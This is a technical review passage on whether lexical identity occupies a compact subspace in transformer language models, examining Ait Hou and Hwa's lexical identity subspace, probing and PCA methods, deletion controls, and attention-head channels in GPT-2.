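# Lexical identity subspaces in transformer language models

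## What it would mean for word identity to have its own subspace

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, reads text in small units called tokens and represents each one by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at the word "bank" encodes which word it is, what it means in the sentence, its grammar and its surroundings. Word identity, or lexical identity, is the fact that the word is "bank" and not "shore" or "lender", whatever sense it has. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models want to know where the vector encodes this fact. It might occupy a subspace, a small set of directions that an analyst can find and delete with elementary linear algebra. It might also extend over the whole vector, or fade as the model processes the sentence.

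Whether word identity has its own subspace matters for editing models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that many neurons which seem to mix two unrelated concepts are responding to one written word with two meanings. They also argue that, through these neurons, edits to a model's knowledge of one meaning affect its knowledge of the other.

### One word's path through the model

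A tokenizer splits the sentence "The river flooded its bank" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer words are split into pieces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a GPT-like, or "decoder-only", model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of *d* numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The row for "bank" becomes the starting vector at the fifth position.

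Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. It is a vector with *d* entries, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The first addition in a layer comes from its attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. If a head at "bank" gives most of its weight to an earlier "river", it adds information about rivers to the vector at "bank". It can't do this in "the bank of the river", because in a decoder-only model later words can't affect the vector at "bank". A bidirectional model such as BERT can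 use the words on both sides.

The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position alone. One matrix maps the stream to a wider list of numbers, a nonlinear function *g* acts on each number separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to *d* numbers:

MLP activations = *g*(stream × *W*<sub>in</sub>)

addition to the stream = MLP activations × *W*<sub>out</sub>

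After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "bank" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Because the model has to predict what follows "bank" rather than "bank" itself, training rewards keeping the word recoverable from the stream only to the extent that this helps prediction at this position or a later one.

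Because layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the embedding of "bank" and every later contribution, but the embedding can't necessarily be recovered from that sum. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in a subspace until some layer deletes it, and they saw hints that certain neurons and heads delete information by adding the negative of what they read. They also found that in models with a large *d*, the token embeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. This is an early reason to expect word identity to occupy a small subspace, though it concerns only the embeddings, before any layer has added to them.

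The MLP activations and the residual stream are different spaces, so a result about one may not hold for the other. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions; the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer and a stream of 768 dimensions. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior, so no single coordinate of the stream has a privileged role. The MLP activations cannot be rotated this way because the function *g* acts on each neuron separately, which is why Ferrando and colleagues expect individual neurons to be meaningful on their own more often than stream coordinates. Removing 20 directions from one layer's MLP activations also differs from removing 20 directions from the stream, because it changes only what that layer adds and leaves the embedding and earlier layers' contributions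 in the stream.

### Directions, projections and probes

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's vectors had only three numbers, and that four words in context had these (invented) values:

| Word in context | Vector | After deleting the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| "bank", by the river | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| "bank", that lends | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| "lender" | (−3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
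| "shore" | (−3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

A direction is a vector *u* of length one, and the dot product *x*·*u* measures how much of *x* lies along it. A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of a given set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. Projecting out a direction means subtracting the part of each vector that lies along it, which leaves *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*. For *u* = (1, 0, 0), this sets the first coordinate to zero, as in the last column. Directions in a real model rarely line up with one coordinate, but the arithmetic is the same. For example, the vector for the "bank" that lends has a dot product of 3.4 with *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and projecting out that direction leaves (0.96, −0.72, 0).

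The deletion changes which words resemble each other. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Before the deletion, the two occurrences of "bank" have a similarity of 0.69, and "bank" (that lends) and "lender" have −0.38. Afterwards, because only meaning remains, the first similarity falls to 0 and the second rises to 1.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. With the weights (1, 0, 0) it gives 3 for both occurrences of "bank" and −3 for the other two words, so it detects "bank" without error. After the deletion it gives 0 for all four. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fit probes of this type by regression, with one column of weights per word, and compare them with small neural networks that can also detect nonlinear patterns.

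Unlike probes, principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction at right angles to the earlier ones that accounts for most of the remaining variance. In the table, the first component is word identity, (1, 0, 0), with a variance of 9, and the second is the contrast between money and rivers, with a variance of 2. Together they account for all the variance, and the first alone accounts for 82%. The order of the components depends on the values in the table; if the 2s were 5s, the contrast in meaning would have a variance of 12.5 and come first. Analysts who want word identity from PCA therefore have to remove meaning beforehand. Subtracting "lender" from the "bank" that lends cancels the shared meaning and leaves (6, 0, 0). Ait Hou and Hwa derive their lexical identity subspace (LIS) from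 differences of this kind.

### Token, word form, lemma and sense

Word identity can mean several things, depending on what counts as the same word. A token is a unit in the model's vocabulary, and it does not always match a word. GPT-2 has one token for "bank" at the start of a text and another for "bank" after a space, and a long word may take three or four tokens. The word form is the spelling, which all senses of "bank" share. The lemma is the dictionary form, which groups "walk" with "walked". All three differ from sense, which is the meaning a word has in a given sentence.

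| Pair | What the two share | What a test has to find |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" (river) and "bank" (money) | Token, word form and lemma | A part of the vector that stays the same when the sense changes |
| "bank" and "lender" | Roughly, the meaning | A part that changes when the meaning stays the same |
| "walk" and "walked" | Lemma | For the lemma, a part that stays the same; for the word form, a part that changes |

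Neither of the first two tests is enough alone. Two occurrences of "bank" may have similar vectors only because all vectors in that layer are similar, and "bank" and "lender" may have different vectors because they are only loosely synonymous. Ait Hou and Hwa combine the two tests by comparing pairs of occurrences that share a word, a sense, both, or neither, and asking whether sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a sense.

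A subspace for lemmas must treat "walk" and "walked" alike, while one for word forms must keep them apart, so the same result cannot confirm both. Li and Subramani test the lemma. Their probes for lexical identity must output "walk" for "walked", and separate probes test for the inflection, here the past tense. Ait Hou and Hwa write about word form but label their matched condition "Same-Lemma". When the tokenizer splits a word, both studies use the vector at its last token, which for some words is only an ending.

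### Four strengths of the claim

At its weakest, the claim that word identity has its own subspace means only that a linear probe can identify the word from the vector. A probe with thousands of weights can succeed by memorising its training examples, so Li and Subramani use control labels. They assign every word form a random class, train an identical probe on these classes, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is meant to show how much of the real probe's accuracy reflects linguistic structure.

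A stronger version of the claim is that a few dimensions are enough, so an analyst could keep perhaps twenty directions, discard the rest and still identify the word. In the table above, one direction distinguishes "bank" from the other words but does not separate its "lender" sense from its "shore" sense. The number of directions needed for a whole vocabulary is a separate question.

A still stronger claim is that deleting those few dimensions removes word identity. This does not follow from the second version, because the vector may hold the same information twice. Suppose the "bank" that lends is (3, 2.5, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0). The first direction still identifies "bank" perfectly. But after that direction is deleted, a new probe with a threshold of 2.25 can separate "bank" from "lender" using the second position, where "bank" has 2.5 and "lender" has 2. A convincing deletion experiment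 therefore trains a new probe on what is left, because the old probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

In the strongest version, the model's later layers take word identity from this subspace and use it. The structure of attention heads gives some reason to expect this, since each head's matrices confine it to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, give the example of a circuit that completes "Harry" with "Potter" if the full name appeared earlier in the text. One step uses only position to find the previous token, and another depends only on which token is there. They accordingly define a semantic subspace as an independent part of the vector that can fully determine where a head attends.

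They also show that such independence is hard to achieve, because most current models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer. This divides the part that carries the token by the length of the whole vector, which depends on all the other parts. The subspaces stay strictly separate only if each part has a constant length and lies at right angles to the rest. The damage may be small in practice. In models trained on addition, artificial changes of up to 10% in these lengths shifted a head's attention to the wrong token about 1% of the time.

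Evidence for the strongest version has to come from intervening on the model. Ait Hou and Hwa distinguish probes, which test what a representation encodes, from ablation (disabling a component) and patching (swapping in activations from another run), which test whether the information plays a causal role. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports an ablation experiment in which replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages showed that one group of heads matters for copying text verbatim and another for tasks that depend on the meanings of words. However, a stronger version of the claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A head might read the word from 64 dimensions while a second copy sits elsewhere in the residual stream. The model would then use the subspace, but deleting it would not remove the word.

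### After the embedding layer

At the embedding layer, the vector depends only on the token in some models and also on its position in others. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that GPT-2 and similar models add a learned vector for each position. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's LLaMA models instead use rotary embeddings, which bring in position inside the attention heads at every layer. In a LLaMA model, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends therefore start out as the same vector, and a lookup in the embedding matrix recovers the token. It is less clear what happens to that information once the layers start adding to the vector.

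Two papers from 2019 gave the first geometric picture. One, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word in each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older, recurrent model), using words that appear in at least five different contexts. Occurrences of the same word were more similar to each other than to other words, but less so in the upper layers. The paper corrected the raw similarities because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone; in GPT-2's last layer, any two random words have a similarity close to 1. After the correction, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance among that word's occurrences, on average, in every layer of every model. A probe could still identify words, because it needs a consistent difference between them, which can be small compared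 with the other variation.

In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) used BERT's vectors to label each occurrence of an ambiguous word with the sense of its nearest neighbour among annotated examples. This scored 76.1 on SensEval-2, a standard test, compared with 54.8 for always guessing the most common sense. In two-dimensional plots, several senses of "bank" formed separate clusters in BERT, but they were only slightly separated in ELMo and mostly scattered in Flair, which are both recurrent systems.

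Ait Hou and Hwa cite both papers as establishing that contextual vectors cluster by word before they cluster by sense, which goes somewhat beyond the experiments. Ethayarajh compared words with other words and did not separate their senses, while Wiedemann and colleagues compared senses only within a single lemma. The 2026 design compares a shared word against a shared meaning, which neither paper did.

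Later work points to three different answers. The first is that word identity is compact. The LIS is one version of this answer, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) supports another, a subspace that is derived from the weights of token-copying heads and works best for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding". The second is that word identity is spread out. Part of the evidence comes from Ait Hou and Hwa themselves, who could detect the word about equally well from very different groups of neurons. The third is that it fades with depth. Across 25 models, Li and Subramani found lexical identity prominent in early layers and weaker in later ones.

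These answers come largely from separate studies, and the researchers do not always respond to one another's work. Ait Hou and Hwa cite neither Li and Subramani nor the work on token-copying heads. The measurements also differ. The LIS lies in MLP activations and concerns the word form, while the fading appears in the residual stream and concerns the lemma. These differences may explain some of the apparent disagreement.

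## The case for a compact subspace: words compared with their synonyms

The best-known evidence that word identity occupies a compact subspace comes from Ait Hou and Hwa's April 2026 paper on neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. Researchers usually attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Ait Hou and Hwa proposed that many of these neurons respond to a single written word. To test this, they separated the effect of sharing a word from the effect of sharing a meaning. They then looked for the directions behind the effect of sharing a word and concluded that it occupies at most 1% of the dimensions of the MLP activations.

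### Four kinds of sentence pairs

The experiment compares one layer's MLP activations at a word in two different sentences, under four conditions:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *Both*: two sentences about a bank that lends | *Word only*: a bank that lends and the bank of a river |
| Different word | *Sense only*: a word and its synonym | *Neither*: two unrelated words |

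Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, a collection of texts from the 1960s in which annotators marked words with their senses in WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. They started with 494 nouns and verbs that have at least two senses, each with eight or more sentences. They dropped 31 very common verbs, such as "have" and "take", because their senses often differ in grammar more than in meaning. After further cleaning, 407 words remained (156 nouns and 251 verbs), with about ten sentences per sense. The two senses chosen for each word are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, with no pair scoring above 0.22 on the Wu-Palmer scale, which measures closeness from 0 to 1.

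Each word supplied about 100 sentence pairs for every condition except *sense only*, which requires a synonym that occurs in at least three SemCor sentences. Only 251 words have such a synonym, and they supplied about 50 pairs each. For the *neither* condition, Ait Hou and Hwa paired sentences containing randomly chosen unrelated words.

The comparison covered nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B with 70 billion. In all nine, *word only* pairs had more similar activations than *sense only* pairs. The full order, from most to least similar, was *both*, *word only*, *sense only*, *neither*.

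### The ratio R_lex

To put a number on this, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the gap between the two mixed conditions by the gap between the two extreme ones:

*R*<sub>lex</sub> = (*word only* − *sense only*) / (*both* − *neither*)

Here each name stands for the average cosine similarity in that condition. The ratio is easiest to interpret if similarities simply add up. Suppose that unrelated words have a similarity of *c*, that sharing a word form adds *L*, and that sharing a meaning adds *S*. Then:

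- *neither* = *c*
- *word only* = *c* + *L*
- *sense only* = *c* + *S*
- *both* = *c* + *L* + *S*

The numerator becomes *L* − *S* and the denominator *L* + *S*, so

*R*<sub>lex</sub> = (*L* − *S*) / (*L* + *S*)

A value of 1 means that only word form matters, 0 means that form and meaning matter equally, and −1 means that only meaning matters. Word form's share of the combined effect, *L* / (*L* + *S*), equals (1 + *R*<sub>lex</sub>) / 2.

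In LLaMA-2-70B, the *word only* similarity is 0.117, the *sense only* similarity is 0.076, and *R*<sub>lex</sub> is 0.45. The difference between the similarities, *L* − *S*, is 0.041. This is 45% of *L* + *S*, so *L* + *S* is about 0.091, with *L* about 0.066 and *S* about 0.025. Word form therefore supplies about 72% of the combined effect, but the combined effect is small. With a similarity of 0.117, two occurrences of the same word in different senses have activations that are almost at right angles.

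The assumption that similarities add up fails at the embedding layer, where both senses of "bank" have the same vector. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows four occurrences of the word in GPT-2 Small, which separate only as the layers add context. At the embedding layer, sharing a sense therefore adds nothing once the word is the same, and *both* equals *word only*. Synonyms still have more similar embeddings than unrelated words, so *S* isn't zero in the other row of the table, and the ratio becomes (*L* − *S*) / *L*. GPT-2's embeddings have a ratio of 0.713, so *S* is 29% of *L* and the share of word form is 78%, compared with 86% under the additive formula. In GPT-2's first layer *both* and *word only* are still close together, and the gap grows by the middle layers, so percentages for early layers are rough.

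The ratio varies widely with depth:

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 (last layer) |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 (last layer) |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 (last layer) |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 (seventh of 12) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 (last layer) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 (39th of 40) |

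Even the lowest of these values, 0.209, corresponds to a share of about 60% for word form. The decline isn't steady, though. In ELECTRA, a bidirectional model like BERT, the ratio more than doubles between the seventh layer and the last, from 0.250 to 0.542. In LLaMA-2-13B, it drops to 0.262 about a quarter of the way up, climbs back to 0.476 in the middle, and falls again. In LLaMA-2-70B, it stays between roughly 0.35 and 0.45 across all 80 layers.

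Ait Hou and Hwa use the ratio for the embeddings as a baseline. In all six decoder-only models for which they report this baseline, including Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, the ratio is higher for the first layer's MLP activations. They conclude that the network amplifies the effect of word form beyond what reusing a token would produce. The evidence for amplification is thin. The increase is between 0.015 and 0.031 in five of the models and reaches 0.096 only in LLaMA-2-13B. Cosine similarities in the two spaces are also not strictly comparable, because the MLP's nonlinear function changes them. Every ratio they list for a later layer is below the baseline. There is much better evidence that the word effect persists through the whole depth of the network.

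### Checks on the comparison

Because SemCor's texts are old, Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison with CoarseWSD-20, a set of Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns. In GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B, *word only* pairs were again more similar than *sense only* pairs at every layer. They say that GPT-2's ratios closely match the earlier ones, but the new ones are considerably higher, at 0.98 in the first layer and 0.57 in the last, compared with 0.74 and 0.29 on SemCor. At a few late layers, synonyms were hardly more similar than unrelated words. The order of the four conditions also holds in GPT-2 when similarity is measured by counting the neurons active in both sentences instead of by cosine, and in all the models for the outputs of attention heads.

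Only 251 of the 407 words have a usable synonym, so Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether these words are typical. They computed *both* minus *word only* for each word and found no significant difference between words with and without a synonym. In the additive model, this gap equals *S*, the effect of meaning, because the two conditions share the word and differ in sense. The test therefore shows that meaning matters about equally in the two groups, but it does not measure the effect of word form. Ait Hou and Hwa mistakenly describe the gap as the core of the word effect, and they make the same mistake when comparing nouns and verbs. They read the larger gap for nouns as a stronger effect of word identity, but it indicates a stronger effect of sense.

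Ait Hou and Hwa also calculate the ratio (*word only* − *neither*) / (*both* − *neither*), which is a more convincing check. It needs no synonyms, so it covers all 407 words. In the additive model, this ratio is exactly the share of word form. Its values follow a similar pattern across the layers.

A harder problem is that synonyms seldom have identical meanings. A word and its WordNet synonym may share only part of their meaning, whereas two occurrences of "bank" are the same word, so *S* would be too small and *R*<sub>lex</sub> too large. One remedy is to use *both* minus *word only*, which estimates the effect of meaning without synonyms. If this difference were much larger than *sense only* minus *neither*, imperfect synonyms would be a likely reason. Part of speech may bias the ratio in the opposite direction, because WordNet synonyms always belong to the same part of speech, while two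 randomly chosen words are often a noun and a verb. If Ait Hou and Hwa did not match the unrelated words by part of speech, shared grammar raises every condition except *neither*, which increases *S* and lowers *R*<sub>lex</sub>.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) gives evidence that a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, distinguishes between the senses of a word. Changing a word's sense moved its activations much further than reordering the sentence around it did. The median distances in the middle layers were 0.546 and 0.223, and changing the sense had the larger effect at every layer. High *word only* similarity would be unsurprising if models hardly distinguished the two senses, but at least in this case the model does distinguish them, and the similarity remains despite that.

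These word-level results all concern the outputs of single components. Experiments on whole sentences provide independent evidence for the residual stream. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used sets of three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the anchor's words but changes the meaning. An invented example is "The dog chased the cat", "The hound ran after the kitty" and "The cat chased the dog". They turned each sentence into one vector per layer by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last token. A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

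Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models failed many of these tests at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning helped only in the upper half of the network. Models trained to place similar meanings close together did almost perfectly when the distractor named a different entity, but still struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

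The effect persists in newer models and a different space, which supports Ait Hou and Hwa's ordering. This is weaker evidence than the four-way comparison because a distractor with one changed color still shares most of the anchor's meaning as well as its words. The sentence test also doesn't measure how many directions the word effect requires.

### How Ait Hou and Hwa build the subspace

Ait Hou and Hwa average the MLP activations of a word over its sentences and do the same for a synonym. Before running PCA, they subtract the second average from the first to cancel the shared meaning, as in the three-number example, where "lender" was subtracted from "bank". Doing this for 62 words gives 62 difference vectors.

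PCA then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The first *k* of them span the lexical identity subspace, which Ait Hou and Hwa project out of each activation vector before they compute the similarities again. If the subspace holds the word effect, the gap between *word only* and *sense only* should close. They report the results for two models, averaged over layers:

| Model and directions removed | Share of dimensions | Gap | Fall in gap | *R*<sub>lex</sub> |
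|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | – | 0.119 | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 0.3% | 0.087 | 27% | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, 20 | 0.7% | 0.047 | 61% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2, 50 | 1.6% | −0.028 | reversed | below 0 |
| Pythia-1B, none | – | 0.097 | – | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1B, 10 | 0.1% | 0.062 | 36% | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1B, 20 | 0.2% | 0.033 | 66% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, 50 | 0.6% | −0.032 | reversed | below 0 |

The widely quoted figure of 20 dimensions comes from the middle rows. Ait Hou and Hwa write in their main text that removing 20 directions reduces the gap by 37–51%, but those percentages are the fall in *R*<sub>lex</sub>. The gap falls by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B, so they understate the reduction. Removing 50 directions reverses the sign of the gap, and they conclude that this eliminates the effect of word form.

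This change is large for such a small deletion. Deleting twenty randomly chosen directions from GPT-2's 3,072 MLP dimensions would remove on average less than 1% of a vector's squared length and would barely alter its similarities. Ait Hou and Hwa also report that filtering out the subspace improves performance at telling word senses apart, which suggests that the deletion leaves intact at least some information about meaning.

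### What the shrinking gap can show

The gap closes partly because of how the subspace is built. Sixty-two difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, or 61 if PCA first subtracts their average, as it usually does. The top 50 components must therefore account for more than 80% of the variation among these vectors.

Deleting the entire span would make the average vector of each of the 62 words equal to that of its synonym. Synonyms would then be about as similar as two occurrences of one word in the same sense, which are more similar than two occurrences in different senses. The gap for these words would therefore turn negative even if the difference vectors had nothing in common from one word to the next.

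Words not used to build the subspace offer a much better test. If removing 20 directions found with 62 words also closed the gap for the other words with synonyms, those directions would have to be shared by many words. The published dose-response gives only one average per model, with no separate result for held-out words, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a general subspace for word identity and how much the particular 62 words.

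The gap can also be zero while word form still has an effect, because the gap is *L* − *S* and reaches zero when form and meaning contribute equally. The table allows a rough estimate of each. Dividing GPT-2's original gap by its *R*<sub>lex</sub> gives 0.183 for *L* + *S*, so *L* is about 0.15 and *S* about 0.03. Removing 20 directions lowers *L* to about 0.08 and leaves *S* at about 0.03. In Pythia-1B, *L* falls from about 0.13 to 0.07. By these estimates, the 20-dimensional subspace holds a little under half of the word effect.

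The case for 50 directions is stronger. If *S* stayed at 0.03 in GPT-2, a gap of −0.028 would put *L* close to zero. This can't be checked, because Ait Hou and Hwa report only that the ratio at that point is negative. These estimates all assume that similarities are additive, and that the average of a ratio over layers is close to the ratio of the averages. The second assumption may not hold, because the table starts from an *R*<sub>lex</sub> of 0.65 for GPT-2, whereas the model's layer-by-layer values average 0.48. The two calculations may use different words or a different kind of average.

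The changes that Ait Hou and Hwa list for the two similarities are also inconsistent with the gaps they report. For GPT-2 with 20 directions removed, they list a rise of 0.019 in *word only* and a fall of 0.054 in *sense only*, which would widen the gap by 0.073, but the reported gap shrinks by 0.072. If both signs are reversed, the changes match the gaps to within rounding in five of the six cases. In the sixth, GPT-2 with 10 directions removed, they are off by 0.008.

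A sign error is the most likely explanation. Deleting the differences between synonyms should make them more similar, which is what the reversed signs would show. But Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the signs as printed. They attribute the drop in synonym similarity to shared meaning that lies partly along the word-form directions, and this explanation loses its basis if similarity actually rose. A rise would need its own explanation, since deleting directions along which words differ could make all words more similar, whether or not they are related. The table omits the *neither* condition, which would show whether this happened.

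### Controls from a parallel experiment on languages

It is also uncertain what the 62 differences contain besides word identity. An average over *n* sentences retains 1/*n* of the sentence-to-sentence variance. With ten sentences for a word and only three for its synonym, the minimum in the *sense only* condition, the difference between the averages would include over 40% of that variance (1/10 + 1/3). PCA would then tend to pick up the directions that vary most in that layer, whatever the cause. Synonyms can also differ in frequency, register and typical grammar, which are distinct from word identity.

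The obvious control is to run PCA on ordinary activations, without reference to synonyms, and remove the same number of directions. The dose-response experiment includes neither this control nor one with random directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used both in an experiment that closely resembles the LIS procedure, with translations in place of synonyms. They gave four models the same math problems in eleven languages and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each problem, they subtracted the average over its translations, which cancels the content and leaves the effect of the language, and then applied PCA.

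The resulting subspaces generalised to problems not used to build them. In one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, ten directions captured 48% of the squared length of the difference between two translations, and 100 directions captured 74%, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions. Ordinary PCA also captured much more than random directions, and in two of the four models it captured more than an established method based on the average vector of each language. The PCA of paired differences did better than ordinary PCA in all four models at the layers compared, which is encouraging for the LIS, but its margin over ordinary PCA was far smaller than its margin over random directions.

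Punglia and colleagues then deleted the subspaces and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language. Probes trained before the deletion often failed. In three of the models, removing ten directions based on language averages cut their accuracy to between 24% and 36%. Removing directions from ordinary PCA also lowered accuracy considerably, while removing random directions did not lower it. But new probes trained after the deletion identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. The subspace captured the most conspicuous differences between languages, but the rest of the vector still contained the information needed to identify them.

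It is not known whether the same would happen with the LIS. Eleven languages are easier to tell apart than thousands of words, and the two experiments concern different spaces. Still, the language results show that a subspace built from paired differences can do well on one measure and yet leave the property fully readable. The LIS results rely on cosine similarity, which mostly reflects the directions in which vectors are large, so word identity could survive in smaller components without changing the similarity much.

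*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) gives an example in which deletion succeeds. It studies how models encode whether a word takes "a" or "an". It deletes a single direction from all token embeddings, then trains a second classifier on what is left, using the same split of training and test words. In all three models, the second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, and a nonlinear classifier also stayed near chance. This is strong evidence that one direction holds the whole distinction in the embeddings. Which article a word takes is a far simpler property than the word's identity, but the method would work equally well for the LIS. One could remove 20 or 50 directions, retrain a classifier to name the word, and see whether it still can.

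### Finding the subspace without synonyms

Finding the LIS requires sense labels and a dictionary of synonyms, so Ait Hou and Hwa tried to find it without either. For 393 words, they replaced the WordNet synonym with the nearest neighbour in GPT-2's embedding layer and built a second subspace from these pairs. Its overlap with the original was between 0.19 and 0.25, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.026 for random subspaces. If overlap has its usual definition, an average of squared cosines, 0.25 is equivalent to sharing five of the 20 directions. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a partial recovery and say that finding a fully unsupervised method remains an open problem. That seems fair, particularly since a word's nearest neighbour may be a plural or a related word rather than a synonym.

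The random baseline makes it unclear which activations were compared. Under that definition, two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a space with *n* dimensions have an expected overlap of 20/*n*. For GPT-2's MLP activations, which have 3,072 dimensions, that would be 0.0065. The published baseline of 0.026 equals 20/768, and 768 is the width of the residual stream and the embeddings. Ait Hou and Hwa may have compared two subspaces of the residual stream, in which case the result is little evidence about the subspace in the dose-response table. Or they may have compared subspaces of the MLP activations but calculated the baseline with the wrong width. The overlap would then be about 29 to 38 times the chance level, far more than the seven to ten times they reported.

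The difference matters because the dose-response result covers only MLP activations. Ait Hou and Hwa infer that the word effect carries over to the residual stream because the stream is the sum of attention and MLP outputs, which both show the effect. That is plausible for the ordering of the four conditions, and the sentence experiments by Rizwan and colleagues are consistent with this. But removing 20 directions from the stream might not remove a similar share of the effect. The stream also contains the token embedding, and the contributions from different layers may point in different directions, in which case their sum would need more dimensions than any one of them.

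*On Entity Identification in Language Models* reports that, in the early layers of decoder-only models, a low-dimensional linear subspace represents which entity a text mentions. This suggests that the residual stream contains compact subspaces of a related kind, but it doesn't confirm that one exists for word forms. Entities differ from word forms because one person can have several names and several people can share a name.

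*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a search that divides the residual stream into subspaces without labels, then examines which inputs lie close together in each. Some subspaces grouped inputs by their current token. One grouped inputs containing exactly the name "John", while another, at the same point in the model, grouped first names in general together with a little more of the context. A third sorted most inputs by token but put different tokens together when they were fairly rare and repeated in the text. Information about the current token therefore appeared in several subspaces, at different levels of detail.

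## The case for a subspace defined by what attention heads read and write

The LIS comes from comparing activations, so it depends on the words and sentences that Ait Hou and Hwa chose. Researchers can also start from the model's weights, which are the same for every sentence. Each attention head's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it can read from and write to. If certain heads mainly copy tokens, their weights should indicate which directions carry a token's identity.

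### Why a head handles few dimensions

A head multiplies the vectors it copies by a matrix that is the product of two narrower ones. The value matrix *V* reduces the *d* numbers of the residual stream to a much shorter list of *m* numbers, and the output matrix *O* expands these back to *d* numbers. The product *OV* therefore maps the stream to itself, but everything must pass through the *m* numbers in between.

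In GPT-2 Small, *d* is 768 and *m* is 64, so *OV* has a rank (the number of independent directions in its output) of at most 64. When a head copies from a position, it therefore ignores at least 704 independent directions of the vector there, and what it adds to the stream lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The same rank limit applies to the product of the query and key matrices, which determine how much weight each position gets.

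Heads that copy tokens work within this limit. Elhage and colleagues described the two heads in circuits like the one that completes "Harry" with "Potter":

1. At every position, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position before. At "Potter", it adds the information that the previous token was "Harry".
2. At a later "Harry", an induction head searches for positions whose previous token was "Harry". It finds "Potter", copies that token's identity to the current position, and so makes "Potter" a likely next token.

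In this circuit, a token's identity passes through a head twice, first "Harry" and then "Potter". In GPT-2 Small, 64 dimensions must be enough to carry it each time, at least for the tokens that the circuit copies correctly. This doesn't yet establish a single subspace for word identity, because each head could use a different 64-dimensional subspace.

### Low-rank channels in GPT-2

Two heads might communicate through far fewer than 64 dimensions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for such narrow channels in a circuit that earlier research had mapped in GPT-2 Small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". One head detects that "John" occurs twice, and several inhibition heads pass this on to a mover head, which copies a name to the output. Because of the inhibition, the mover head gives less weight to "John".

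To measure how strongly two heads are connected, they used a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

composition score = ‖*W*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub>‖ / (‖*W*<sub>1</sub>‖ × ‖*W*<sub>2</sub>‖)

Here ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *W*. The score is high if the earlier head writes to the directions that the later head reads from. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

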